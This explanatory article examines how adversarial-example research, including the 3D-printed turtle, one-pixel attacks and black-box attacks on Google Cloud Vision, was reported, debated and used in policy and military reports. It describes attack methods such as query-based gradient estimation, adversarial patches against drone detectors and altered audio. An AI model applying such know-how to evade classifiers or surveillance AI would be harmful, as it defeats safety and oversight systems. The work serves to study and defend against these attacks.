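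Later retellings linked the experiment more closely to Google's products. Light Stalking's *Google's Photo AI Mistakes a Turtle for a Gun*, which credits The Verge, refers to "Google's photo AI project". DIYPhotography's *MIT Tricks Google's Vision AI into thinking a turtle is a gun* uses a name similar to Cloud Vision, Google's paid image-labelling service. The students did attack Cloud Vision that December, but they used altered image files, not the turtle.

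Engadget's *MIT students trick an AI into classifying this turtle as a gun* (2017) named Inception v3 but called the flaw "a problem in all neural networks". The turtle paper tested only that model, though the broader claim was reasonable because earlier work had found adversarial examples for many kinds of network. Athalye told Vanian that similar tools from Microsoft and the University of Oxford had also failed, and speculated that Facebook's and Amazon's would too.

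Quartz asked the companies about their own systems. Amazon said its image-recognition algorithms were resistant to adversarial examples. Facebook said it was exploring defences but hadn't implemented any, and Google and Microsoft declined to comment. The students hadn't tried the turtle on Amazon's service, so their experiment couldn't show whether Amazon was right.

### Who brought up airports

Reporters did not invent most of the frightening scenarios. MIT CSAIL's news item mentioned self-driving cars and a terrorist trying to get a bomb past airport screening. It also suggested that the method could make a bomb look like a tomato to a classifier, or make an object "entirely invisible". Digital Trends included the tomato and the invisible object, and attributed the warning to the researchers.

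Athalye gave more examples in interviews. In Vice's *'We Should Be Worried' This Computer Thought a Turtle Was a Gun*, he described someone changing a 15 mph speed-limit sign so that a car reads it as 75, and a suitcase designed to get past an airport scanner. He told Vanian that burglars might wear T-shirts that make a home security camera see trucks instead of people. Vanian wrote that Athalye conceded this was "all speculation".

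News reports left out some of the university's own cautions. MIT CSAIL had mentioned that airports use X-rays, but Vice, Quartz and Vanian all discussed airport security without saying so.

Some reporters added scenarios that were not in the students' post or the university's item. In *Turtle or rifle?*, written for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, Guo suggested that someone could use adversarial objects to unlock a phone or make payments. Gizmodo's *MIT Researchers Trick AI Into Thinking 3D-Printed Turtle Is a Rifle* raised the question of what would happen if a security robot reported a serious threat because of a turtle. Of all these scenarios, the robot is the closest to what the students showed, since their turtle caused a false alarm rather than a missed weapon.

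Digital Trends quoted Athalye's explanation of the label: "The rifle and espresso classes were chosen uniformly at random." Inception v3 has 1,000 labels, and most are harmless. The experiment therefore didn't show a special tendency to mistake things for guns, though the security concern remains because an attacker could choose "rifle" deliberately. The random choice was easy to miss because the students left it out of their blog post, and the version of the paper available to reporters mentioned it only in the description of the experiments. The 2018 conference version mentions it in the introduction.

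### "Every angle"

The students themselves claimed success at every viewpoint. The 82% success rate was in a table in the paper, so a reporter who relied on their blog post and MIT CSAIL's item would not have seen it. Vice wrote "no matter the angle" and Guo wrote "from every angle", and neither gave a rate.

Athalye and colleagues also made a strong general claim in the October 2017 version of their paper, writing that they "definitively show that adversarial examples pose a real threat in the physical world". Tom's Hardware's *Adversarial Turtle?* quoted that sentence in full. For the conference version, the researchers changed it to say that robust adversarial objects exist in the physical world, which their evidence supports much better. They kept the caption about every viewpoint, though, and still described adversarial examples as a practical concern.

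Outlets introduced other exaggerations when they rewrote each other's stories. Engadget reported that the students were interested in making an image that would fool an AI "every time". All3DP's *Neural Network Tricked into Thinking 3D Printed Turtle is a Rifle*, whose wording closely follows Engadget's, reported this aim as a result, saying that the students had set themselves the challenge and that "they succeeded admirably".

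PC Perspective's *Sir, place the turtle on the ground and back away slowly* (2017) wrongly said that the students had introduced different angles and lighting, "which created enough noise" to fool the classifier. They had designed the turtle's pattern to work despite such changes.

### One changed pixel

The single-pixel attack reached the news at about the same time as the turtle, and Gizmodo first credited the turtle to the Japanese researchers behind the single-pixel attack. It later published a correction.

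*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) uses a method that needs only the percentages the classifier gives each label, not its gradients. Each candidate attack is a list of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new amounts of red, green and blue. The software starts with 400 random candidates and combines them to make 400 new ones. Each new candidate replaces its parent if it does better, for example by giving the wrong label a higher percentage. This can continue for 100 rounds, or about 40,000 trials for one picture and one target label. The attack changes only one pixel but can change its color by any amount, so a person may be able to see the change.

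News stories reported a success rate of 74%. That figure came from the researchers. A blog post, *One-Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017), quotes the abstract of the time, which gave 73.8% and an average confidence of 98.7%. A later version of the paper has lower figures and explains more about the pictures:

| Pictures | Size in pixels | Changed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 thumbnails, altered version | 32 × 32 | 68.4% on average |
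| CIFAR-10 thumbnails, original version | 32 × 32 | 22.6% to 35.2%, depending on the network |
| ImageNet photographs | 227 × 227 | 16.0% |

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. The altered version came from Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning competitions, and some of its pictures were already blurred, rotated or clipped, or had bad pixels. Su and colleagues considered this more realistic, but the pictures behind the headline figure may therefore have been harder to classify even before the attack. For each of these pictures, the researchers tried all nine wrong labels and counted a success if at least one attempt worked.

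For the photographs, the network was AlexNet, which was already several years old, and its average confidence in the wrong label was only 22.9%. One pixel is also a much larger part of a 32 by 32 thumbnail, which has 1,024 pixels, than of a 227 by 227 photograph, which has 51,529.

Gizmodo reported that the pictures had 1,024 pixels each, the most useful single fact for judging the result. Geeks Are Sexy, citing the BBC, gave the 74% success rate and the examples of a taxi and a stealth bomber labelled "dog", but not the size of the pictures. Its readers could easily have imagined ordinary photographs, for which the later success rate was less than a quarter as high.

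### The rifles labelled "helicopter"

In December 2017, the turtle's makers announced an attack on a commercial Google product. Their blog post, labsix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), acknowledged that the full access they had needed for the turtle is "rarely applicable" to deployed systems. This was the main limit that most news stories about the turtle had left out. The students pointed it out seven weeks after those stories, when they had a method that didn't need full access.

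Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, could send pictures to Cloud Vision and see some labels and scores, but they couldn't compute its gradient. They estimated the gradient from the scores instead:

gradient ≈ (1 / *nσ*) · Σᵢ εᵢ · *F*(*x* + *σ*εᵢ)

Here *x* is the current picture, εᵢ is one of *n* random noise patterns, *σ* is the strength of the noise, and *F* is the score the service returns. The software tries each pattern and its opposite. If a pattern raises the score and its opposite lowers it, the software moves the picture in the direction of that pattern. Adding up many such results shows roughly how to change every pixel at once.

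For the helicopter example, the researchers started with a photograph of several rifles. Their software repeatedly lowered the highest score among all gun-related labels until those labels disappeared from the results. The attack was untargeted, so the researchers had not chosen "helicopter" as the new label. The experiment showed a commercial service failing to label a weapon, the kind of hypothetical error described in the airport stories. But it was a digital attack on one photograph, and the paper gives no success rate for Cloud Vision.

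The same paper includes a targeted attack, in which Cloud Vision labels a picture of two skiers "dog". The software started with a photograph of a dog and gradually made it look like the skiers, while keeping "dog" among the labels. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, a 2019 paper, estimates that this picture took about 20,000 queries.

MIT CSAIL's *Fooling Google's image-recognition AI 1000x faster* again mentioned a terrorist with a disguised bomb. It described the turtle experiment as a network mistaking "a photo of a turtle" for a gun, leaving out the physical object that had made the experiment new. The "1000x" in its headline, like "a thousand times faster" in New Scientist's, is the top of a range. Ilyas and colleagues claimed to need 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier methods, and they deliberately didn't measure how long an attack takes.

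Writing in Fortune, Morris (2017) noted a limit that most of the turtle stories had left out. In *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns*, he explained that the attack altered flat digital images, while a self-driving car uses richer data that is harder to manipulate. He was less accurate about the method. He wrote that the researchers changed the picture "pixel-by-pixel", which was the slow approach they had replaced. He also called the changes imperceptible, but people may well have been able to see them, because the paper allowed each pixel value to change by up to a tenth of the brightness range, about 14 times the limit for the panda.

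MIT Technology Review's *Computer Vision Algorithms Are Still Way Too Easy to Trick* distinguished the two experiments. It described the turtle's target as "an image classifier developed by Google" and explained that in the later experiment the students had only partial information about the system. IEEE Spectrum's *Hacked Dog Pics Can Play Tricks on Computer Vision AI* opened with a car mistaking a child for a plastic bag, but quoted Engstrom, one of the researchers, saying there had been no notable incidents yet.

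People sometimes date the helicopter story to 2018 because the researchers replaced their December paper the following April with *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). labsix's press page lists the coverage under the later title.

### Stop signs and readers

By the end of 2017, reporters were using the stickered stop sign as a comparison in stories about other experiments. Morris mentioned stickers that made "an AI misread traffic signs", which is accurate because the researchers had tested sign classifiers. The New York Times made the same comparison less carefully in its story on voice commands.

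Researchers had already questioned how far the sign results extended. Athalye and colleagues noted in their conference paper that rival work on physical attacks had produced only a few data points on nonstandard classifiers. The criticism came from competitors, but it was fair, since the stop-sign researchers had trained both of their classifiers themselves. In Vice, Athalye said of his own road-sign example that the attacker would also need to know how the car recognizes signs.

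Headlines show what editors chose to emphasise, but finding out what the public came to believe would take a survey or an experiment. The comments under the Tom's Hardware article are a small, unrepresentative sample of readers' reactions. One reader joked about gun control. Another thought the turtle's markings looked like a finger on a trigger, and objected that self-driving cars tend to use several methods at once, which would be hard to fool together without access to the source code. The article had not mentioned the attacker's access.

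## Adversarial examples in arguments about machine understanding

News stories about the turtle and the stop sign mostly asked whether AI was safe. Sceptics of deep learning used the same pictures to ask whether the software understood anything it labelled. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that grasped what a panda is would not change its answer because of noise that nobody can see.
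2. Image classifiers do change their answers because of such noise.
3. So image classifiers do not grasp what a panda is.

The ostrich and panda demonstrations are good evidence that image classifiers of the 2010s could change their answers when images were altered too slightly for people to notice. People disagree about whether understanding would have prevented these errors and whether they have another explanation.

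### The Potemkin village and the barrier of meaning

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the paper that introduced the panda picture, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wrote that even classifiers with excellent test scores were not learning the true concepts behind the labels. They compared such a classifier to a "Potemkin village", a fake settlement built only to impress visitors, because it works on naturally occurring pictures but is exposed as a fake when tested on inputs that almost never occur.

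Two pages later, the same researchers called criticism of deep networks as vulnerable to adversarial examples "somewhat misguided". A deep network with enough units can in principle resist small perturbations, while a shallow linear model cannot, but ordinary training does not require it to. They therefore treated the problem as a fault in training that they hoped to fix, a much milder conclusion than their Potemkin village metaphor suggests.

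In *Deep Learning* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten concerns about the technique. He discussed adversarial examples under the ninth, that the systems' answers "often cannot be fully trusted". He cited the turtle and the stop sign but did not give success rates or mention that the attackers needed full access to the models. He also cited ordinary errors, such as a captioning program that described a parking sign covered in stickers as a well-stocked refrigerator. Mixing attacks with ordinary errors matters little for a claim about trust, since both are reasons to check an answer.

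Marcus's claim that a system "doesn't really understand" comes from another part of the paper and rests mainly on different evidence. People had credited a program from the AI company DeepMind, which had learned to play the video game Breakout, with realising that the best tactic is to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus replied that the program had no concept of a wall or a tunnel. Other researchers had found that a more advanced program failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. He also cited work by Jia and Liang, who added a distracting sentence to passages of text and found that the average accuracy of 16 question-answering models fell from 75% to 36%.

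These changes are in plain view, and a person who knew the game or could read the passage would probably cope with them, so they are better evidence about concepts than the panda is. Marcus thought all these failures occurred because networks do well near their training data and break down further away. He did use the turtle to compare networks with people, writing that no healthy human being would ever mistake a turtle for a rifle.

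In a New York Times essay of November 2018, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that AI had run into a "barrier of meaning", a phrase she took from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. She claimed that AI programs do not understand their inputs or outputs in a humanlike way, and that this leaves them open to unexpected errors and attacks. Her examples included altered images, stickers on stop signs and hidden voice commands. In her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, she asked how anyone could say that networks learn like humans, or surpass them, when changes that don't affect people mislead the networks so easily.

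Mitchell's word "humanlike" makes her claim easier to defend than the three-line argument, because a system could see very differently from people and still understand something.

### People who get a glimpse

People may resist the panda's noise simply because they can't see it, rather than because they understand the image. Zhou and Firestone (2019) point out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that such noise is often too faint for human eyes to register. A toddler who had never heard of pandas would resist the attack just as well as a zoologist. A fair comparison with machines needs changes that people can at least see.

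Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues compared human and machine vision in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They designed each perturbation to mislead ten networks at once, and added a layer to each network that blurs images roughly as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 of the 256 brightness levels. People could see these changes, but they did not make anyone with time to look mistake a cat for a dog.

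In one experiment, 38 people were shown pictures, each for 63 or 71 milliseconds and followed by flickering random patterns. After each picture, they pressed a button to choose between two answers, such as "cat" or "dog". They made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on the originals.

Any noise might make people less accurate by spoiling the picture, so the researchers also tested the same perturbations flipped upside down, which hardly affected the networks. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 did worse with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. So did 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "dog" and "cat" for an airplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the attack's target more often than chance would predict.

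The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from Google and Google DeepMind, describes what appears to be the same experiment. It estimates that the perturbations raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down versions. By contrast, the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that the designers had not used to create them.

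Elsayed and colleagues reported that their pictures generally did not mislead people who had unlimited time to look. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people cats and dogs without a time limit, they made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls, but the researchers acknowledged that the noise might have hidden useful parts of the animals. People who only glimpse a picture therefore seem to share a little of the networks' sensitivity. But the noise was visible, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to changes as faint as those in the panda picture.

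### Guessing the machine's answer

In 2014, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune made adversarial examples without starting from a photograph. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to pictures and keeps the ones that raise a network's confidence in a chosen label. One version changed individual pixels and produced images resembling television static, which a network might label "robin" or "centipede". Another produced regular patterns, such as yellow and black stripes that a network labelled "school bus". The network was often more than 99% confident. The researchers described some of the images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

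These pictures seem to be even stronger evidence against machine understanding than the panda, because they contain nothing recognisable. Zhou and Firestone tested whether people could interpret them. In most of their eight experiments, they told people that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. For a golden blob, the choices might be "bagel" and "pinwheel". Later tests used altered digits and 3D objects from the turtle's makers, including an orange that a classifier labelled "power drill".

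Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine on average.

| What people chose between | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
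| The machine's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Eight squares of static, for a given label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Nine digits, for an altered digit | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Two labels for a 3D object | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels, a person who matched the machine on two of 48 pictures counted as beating chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that, under the same rules, about 45% of people who couldn't see the pictures would count as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the machine on half or more of the pictures.

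Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out implausible options. For a picture containing a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labels "volcano", they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the other choices, since all of these can include a similar glowing shape. With competing labels of this kind for ten pictures, people agreed with the network an average of 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network had picked its answers from 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence. The researchers also made new squares of static, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

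People can pick up some of the same clues as a network, such as a colour or a curve, but they rarely reach the same answer from them. This result is much weaker than the title *Humans can decipher adversarial images* suggests.

Zhou and Firestone also argue that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for a dog, and this point holds despite the criticism. A classifier has to pick a label from its list, so it can't express this distinction. Even at high confidence, its answer to the golden blob may mean only that "bagel" fits better than the other labels. Nguyen and colleagues' pictures are therefore weak evidence that a network takes static for a robin. The forced choice doesn't explain the misclassified panda, because the correct label was available.

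### An omelette with a hint of cat

Veerabadran and colleagues' main experiments removed the time limit and used much fainter noise, with changes of 2 to 16 brightness levels. Almost 400 people took part in each of three experiments. They saw two nearly identical copies of a photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. In one experiment the photograph might show an omelette, with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck".

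With changes of no more than two levels, people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time. That is close to chance, but the sample was large enough to show that it was reliably above 50%, and the effect grew with the strength of the noise. A network that the researchers had not used to design the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. If the noise decided some choices and the rest were random, it decided about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

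Each experiment had a weakness, so the researchers ran several. When the photograph really did show a cat, people might have preferred whichever copy was sharper. The omelette pairs address this objection because people's choices between the same two copies depended on the question they were asked. But whether an omelette looks like a cat is an odd question, and people may have interpreted it in different ways. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024), Elsayed and Mozer report that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and still saw the original object clearly.

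People who know what a cat is are not quite immune to such noise, so the claim that understanding makes a system immune is false if taken literally. A sceptic can still make the weaker claim that noise may influence a system that understands cats but shouldn't make it call an omelette a cat. The classifiers failed to meet that standard, though people meet it when they have time to look.

Goodfellow and Shlens, two of the panda paper's three authors, also worked on this study. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the overlap to subtle statistical patterns in natural pictures that both people and networks respond to. This explanation differs considerably from the panda paper's comparison of classifiers to a Potemkin village.

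### Patterns that people ignore

A network may still have learned something real even if its answers change in response to noise that people resist. Two of the turtle's makers, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, and their colleagues argued this in the 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For example, they perturbed a picture of a dog until a network labelled it "cat", then added it to a new training set with that label. To a person, nearly every picture in the set was mislabelled. A new network trained only on these pictures still did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

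The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that correlate with cats in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and his colleagues called these patterns *non-robust features*, because they help to predict the label but a small change can reverse them. This account is compatible with Goodfellow's linear explanation, which concerns how small changes add up. In the view of Ilyas and his colleagues, a network that relies on such patterns is doing what it was trained to do, which is to predict labels by any means available.

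The philosopher Cameron Buckner took up this result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. He asked whether the patterns are features of the world that people miss, or *artefacts*, by-products of how networks process pictures. Even an artefact can be informative. Lens flare in a photograph isn't part of the scene, but someone who knows how cameras work can use it to tell where the sun was. In Buckner's view, researchers need to know what these patterns are before they can decide whether a network is wrong to use them, even when its errors look alien.

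The sceptics' best reply is that understanding what a panda is includes knowing which features have nothing to do with pandas. A pattern can predict a label perfectly in a set of photographs and still be irrelevant. Dujmović and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added a single pixel to each training picture that indicated its category. The networks learned to rely on that pixel and ignored everything else. The pixel did predict the category, but nobody would say that this taught the networks what a ship is.

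Dujmović and colleagues also reject the idea that adversarial examples don't fool people only because human eyesight is too poor to detect the changes. Some attacks change an object's colour or turn it to an unusual angle, and people see the change but disregard it. Like Marcus's Breakout example, this argument concerns which differences a system treats as important.

The reply is convincing against the classifiers of the 2010s, but it hardly needs the panda example. GoogLeNet could output the label "panda" but couldn't use it to answer a question about what pandas eat or to reach any other conclusion. That is a plainer reason to deny that it understood pandas than its behavior under attack.

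### Theorems and coffee mugs

The plainer reason doesn't apply to today's leading models, which can discuss pandas at length. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) lists some of the field's recent successes in mathematics, including AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean. It then turns to questions such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

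The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four similar ones. The researchers at Google built each group around a question that at least one model had got wrong and at least three of four people had got right. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, their average score fell to 85.8%.

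People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but this figure is inflated because the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest. On a single try, the best models therefore did at least as well as people, though the people saw only a quarter of the final questions.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture and miscounting objects. An AI model sorted the errors, and a second one found almost the same share. The 73% is less lopsided than it sounds, because 58% of the questions include a picture.

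Extra reasoning raised Google's Gemini 4 Carbon's score for consistent success from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. People in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment usually got the answer right when they had longer to look, whereas longer reasoning did little to correct this model's misreading of a picture.

None of these pictures contains an adversarial perturbation. The models made ordinary errors on questions that the researchers selected because models had trouble with them. These errors don't show how a current model would respond to an attack like the one on the panda image.

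Other recent tests of machine vision have had mixed results. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), the best of six models solved 10.6% of 85 visual tasks, such as counting separate regions, while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models have since replaced those six. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses. But in *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did better than people at some spatial judgements. It correctly answered 85.6% of questions about which objects are within a given distance, compared with 71.3% for people, although the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions.

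Suppose someone perturbed a photograph so that one of these models labelled a panda a gibbon. The model could still describe both animals accurately. Its mistake would be like that of a zoologist with bad eyesight, and would be evidence about its vision rather than its knowledge of animals. A sceptic could answer that the zoologist would recover after a closer look, and that fluent answers about pandas may also give a false appearance of understanding. The results on extra reasoning give the first point some support. The second needs different evidence, from the model's answers to questions it can read without difficulty.

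Kelly and colleagues found some evidence of that kind. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model missed a detail that the researchers had changed, and either solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. This is close to what Marcus described in Breakout. But people made similar mistakes. When the researchers asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty, which doesn't mean they don't understand what a treaty is.

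Marcus's claim about trust has held up better than the argument about understanding. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model in the exam, but it would still be expected to get at least one of 16 answers wrong in about 8% of the groups.

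## Government and defence documents

People who write for governments used the famous adversarial examples to argue for research money, tests and rules. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a report for policymakers from Harvard's Belfer Center, opens with a terrorist who needs "only electrical tape and a good pair of walking shoes". The terrorist puts a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, and a self-driving car misclassifies it as a green light. Comiter writes that $1.50 worth of tape would cause an accident at a quiet intersection and, at the largest intersections of big cities, bring the transportation system "to its knees".

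### From "Speed Limit 45" to a green light

Comiter cites a published experiment for each of these examples, but his versions differ from the originals.

| Comiter's version | What the cited researchers found |
|---|---|
| Tape turns a stop sign into a green light for a self-driving car | Two laboratory classifiers labelled hand-cropped pictures of a stickered stop sign as speed limit signs |
| A two-inch piece of white tape on the sign's upper corner does this | The designs used several black and white rectangles, or a set of graffiti stickers |
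| The altered panda becomes a "monkey" | GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon", which is an ape |
| The turtle deceives the classifier from any angle | The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs |
| A sound makes a digital assistant act | A transcription program misread altered files that it received directly; the recordings failed when played aloud |

Both sign classifiers could only label images as road signs, so neither could have output "green light". Replacing the speed limit sign with a green light makes little practical difference, because a car that made either mistake wouldn't stop. Comiter makes a much more important change by moving the experiment into a car and then extending it from one sign to a whole city.

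In a later chapter of his report, Comiter weakens the city scenario by noting that companies developing self-driving cars mostly build their own systems, and that this variety limits how far a single attack can spread. Tape designed against one company's software might have no effect on another company's car. The 2024 tests on four commercial cars support this, since attacks designed against public detectors hardly ever worked on them.

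Comiter expects critics to say that the attacks demand too much skill to be practical, and answers with the example of deepfakes. The methods behind deepfakes were at least as sophisticated, but after someone packaged them in an app, people with no technical background were soon making fake celebrity pornography on ordinary computers. Software for making adversarial examples already existed in 2019, and he thought that turning it into a one-click tool would take a weekend.

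This is a good answer to the objection about skill, but skill is not the only obstacle. Someone making a deepfake can watch the result and try again until it looks right, while someone putting tape on a sign usually can't see how a passing car's software interprets it. Comiter suggests that an attacker could buy a car and extract the AI model from its computer. That would help against the same type of car, but it would take far more than putting tape on a sign.

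### What Comiter proposed

Comiter used the example of a terrorist with tape to win support for "AI security compliance" programmes, modelled on the rules businesses follow to protect card payments. He wanted regulators to make the programmes compulsory for government uses of AI, companies selling AI to the government, and private uses where an attack could do severe harm. They would be optional for other companies.

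An organisation would run a "suitability test" before building an AI system. It would ask what value the system adds, how easily someone could attack it, how much damage an attack would do, what would be lost by going without it, and whether there are alternatives that don't use AI. The result could be full automation, no AI, or something in between with human oversight.

Comiter considers whether a social network should use AI to filter extremist posts. Attackers have a clear motive, and they can keep uploading altered versions until one gets through. But a successful attack leaves the network no worse off than if it had no filter, and there are too many posts for people to check by hand. He concludes that the network should use AI and have staff audit samples of what it lets through. He rates a system that identifies enemy aircraft by radar less favourably, because even if the military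 keeps its training data secret, the enemy can collect equivalent data from its own aircraft, build a substitute model and design attacks against that.

Once the system is running, the organisation would have to guard its training data and models as carefully as passwords, and watch for users who repeatedly submit the same image with small changes. It would also prepare for attacks that succeed. Police, for example, would learn that odd graffiti on a sign may need an immediate response. The organisation would also keep maps of which systems share data or models, so that it could quickly tell which others were exposed by a theft.

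Comiter acknowledges that securing an AI system can make it harder to check for unfairness. Outsiders often do this by examining the system's data and model, but publishing these also helps attackers. He gives the example of software used in bail decisions, where both fairness and security matter, and suggests letting a trusted third party do the audit in private.

Very little of this depends on the green light example. An organisation that has considered what happens if its system fails, and has arranged for people to notice when it does, is also better prepared for ordinary errors. The suitability test's second question, how easy the attack is, would also have been a useful check on the report's introduction.

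### A military scenario

Three years later, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, which does much of its work for the US military, reached a far calmer conclusion in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They also begin with a famous image, the turtle labelled a rifle, and like most people who retell the example, they leave out how often the attack worked. But they then point out that academics had published thousands of papers on such attacks while often ignoring whether anyone could carry them out.

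In the scenario, the US Defense Department ("Blue") is searching for a valuable piece of equipment that its enemy ("Red") wants to hide. Blue has cameras, imaging radar and devices that intercept communications. These sensors produce more data than people can examine, so AI screens it first and people check only what the AI flags. If Red can make the AI miss the equipment, probably nobody will check the data that shows it.

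The researchers assumed that Red has to change physical things, such as the equipment's surface or the signals it sends out. An enemy able to alter image files inside Blue's network could already do more destructive things.

But they used a digital test to find out how much Red needs to know. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, the set of small images also used for the one-pixel attack, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method from the panda paper. When Red lacked access to the model, it trained a substitute and relied on attacks transferring from the substitute to the original.

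| What Red knows about Blue's classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing among the ten categories would score 10%. The researchers considered even the 18% result bad enough to disrupt Blue's operations. They suspected that Red did so well without inside knowledge because CIFAR-10's pictures are very alike, which makes it easy to train a close substitute. They don't state how much they changed each pixel, and a smaller change would probably have done less damage.

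These figures weaken the case for relying on secrecy. Under Comiter's programme, much of the effort would go into protecting data and models, which Zhang and colleagues also recommend. Yet in their test, hiding everything from Red preserved only 10 percentage points of accuracy. They acknowledge that the advantage was minor and say it will vary from case to case.

Another defence lowered accuracy under the black-box attack. Blue could split its training data into three parts, train a model on each, and keep two models in reserve in case Red stole the first. Each model then had less data to learn from, and its accuracy under attack was 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

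### The Jeep in the desert

After these alarming results, the researchers ran a field test. They drove a Jeep around a remote property in the high desert while a professional photographer filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They fixed printed adversarial patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of the three object detectors under attack, which is the best case for the attacker.

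When the researchers pasted the patches into image files, detection rates fell to nearly zero for all three detectors. The printed patches had much less effect. With the drone at about 100 feet, they made two of the detectors misplace the Jeep's boundaries and box it as two objects instead of one. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly and the effect disappeared.

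The trial was small and its results are mostly descriptive, with no success rates for the printed patches. The detectors were also poorly suited to the task, since two were trained on satellite images of towns, and one of these often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. Still, the result points in the same direction as the tests on stop signs and clothing, in which attacks also became much weaker when printed and viewed through a camera.

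Real surveillance aircraft fly much higher than the drone did, so Zhang and colleagues estimate that Red might have to paint patches the size of football fields, which would be useless for a moving vehicle. They also calculate that in video at 30 frames per second, a patch that hides a vehicle in 99% of frames fails about once every 100 frames, so Blue would detect the vehicle every 3.3 seconds and could follow its route. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. As with the stop signs, they probably aren't, so the gaps between detections could be longer.

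### Radar and radio

Imaging radar builds a picture from reflected radio waves, so printed colours have no effect on it. Red could instead use *corner reflectors*, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots. In a simulation, the researchers put a one-foot reflector on each vehicle, and a detector's score for finding and identifying the vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. After they retrained the detector on pictures with reflectors, its score rose to 56. Reflectors also make a place more conspicuous, which might lead Blue to send a plane with a camera.

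A transmitter could add false objects to the radar picture, which would deceive people as well as software. Zhang and colleagues saw no reason for an enemy with such a transmitter to limit itself to noise that fools only AI.

For intercepted speech, the researchers used Carlini and Wagner's method to alter a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that software transcribed it as "continue forward". They then compared how well altered recordings and much cruder tricks worked against a system that recognises speakers by voice, using clips from 100 Mandarin speakers.

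| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini and Wagner's method | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Slightly lower sampling rate | 32% |

The crude tricks mostly worked better than Carlini and Wagner's method, and the most effective one was inaudible to people. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they designed their method to mislead transcription, not speaker recognition. The altered recordings also failed when the researchers sent them by radio, but the radio added so much static that software couldn't transcribe the unaltered ones either.

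Speech is the exception to the study's reassuring conclusion. FAKEBOB, a newer method, works without knowledge of the model's internals, and its designers reported success rates of 70% to 100% for sounds played through the air. The tests took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone, but Zhang and colleagues thought such attacks might be getting close to being militarily useful.

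### What the study left out

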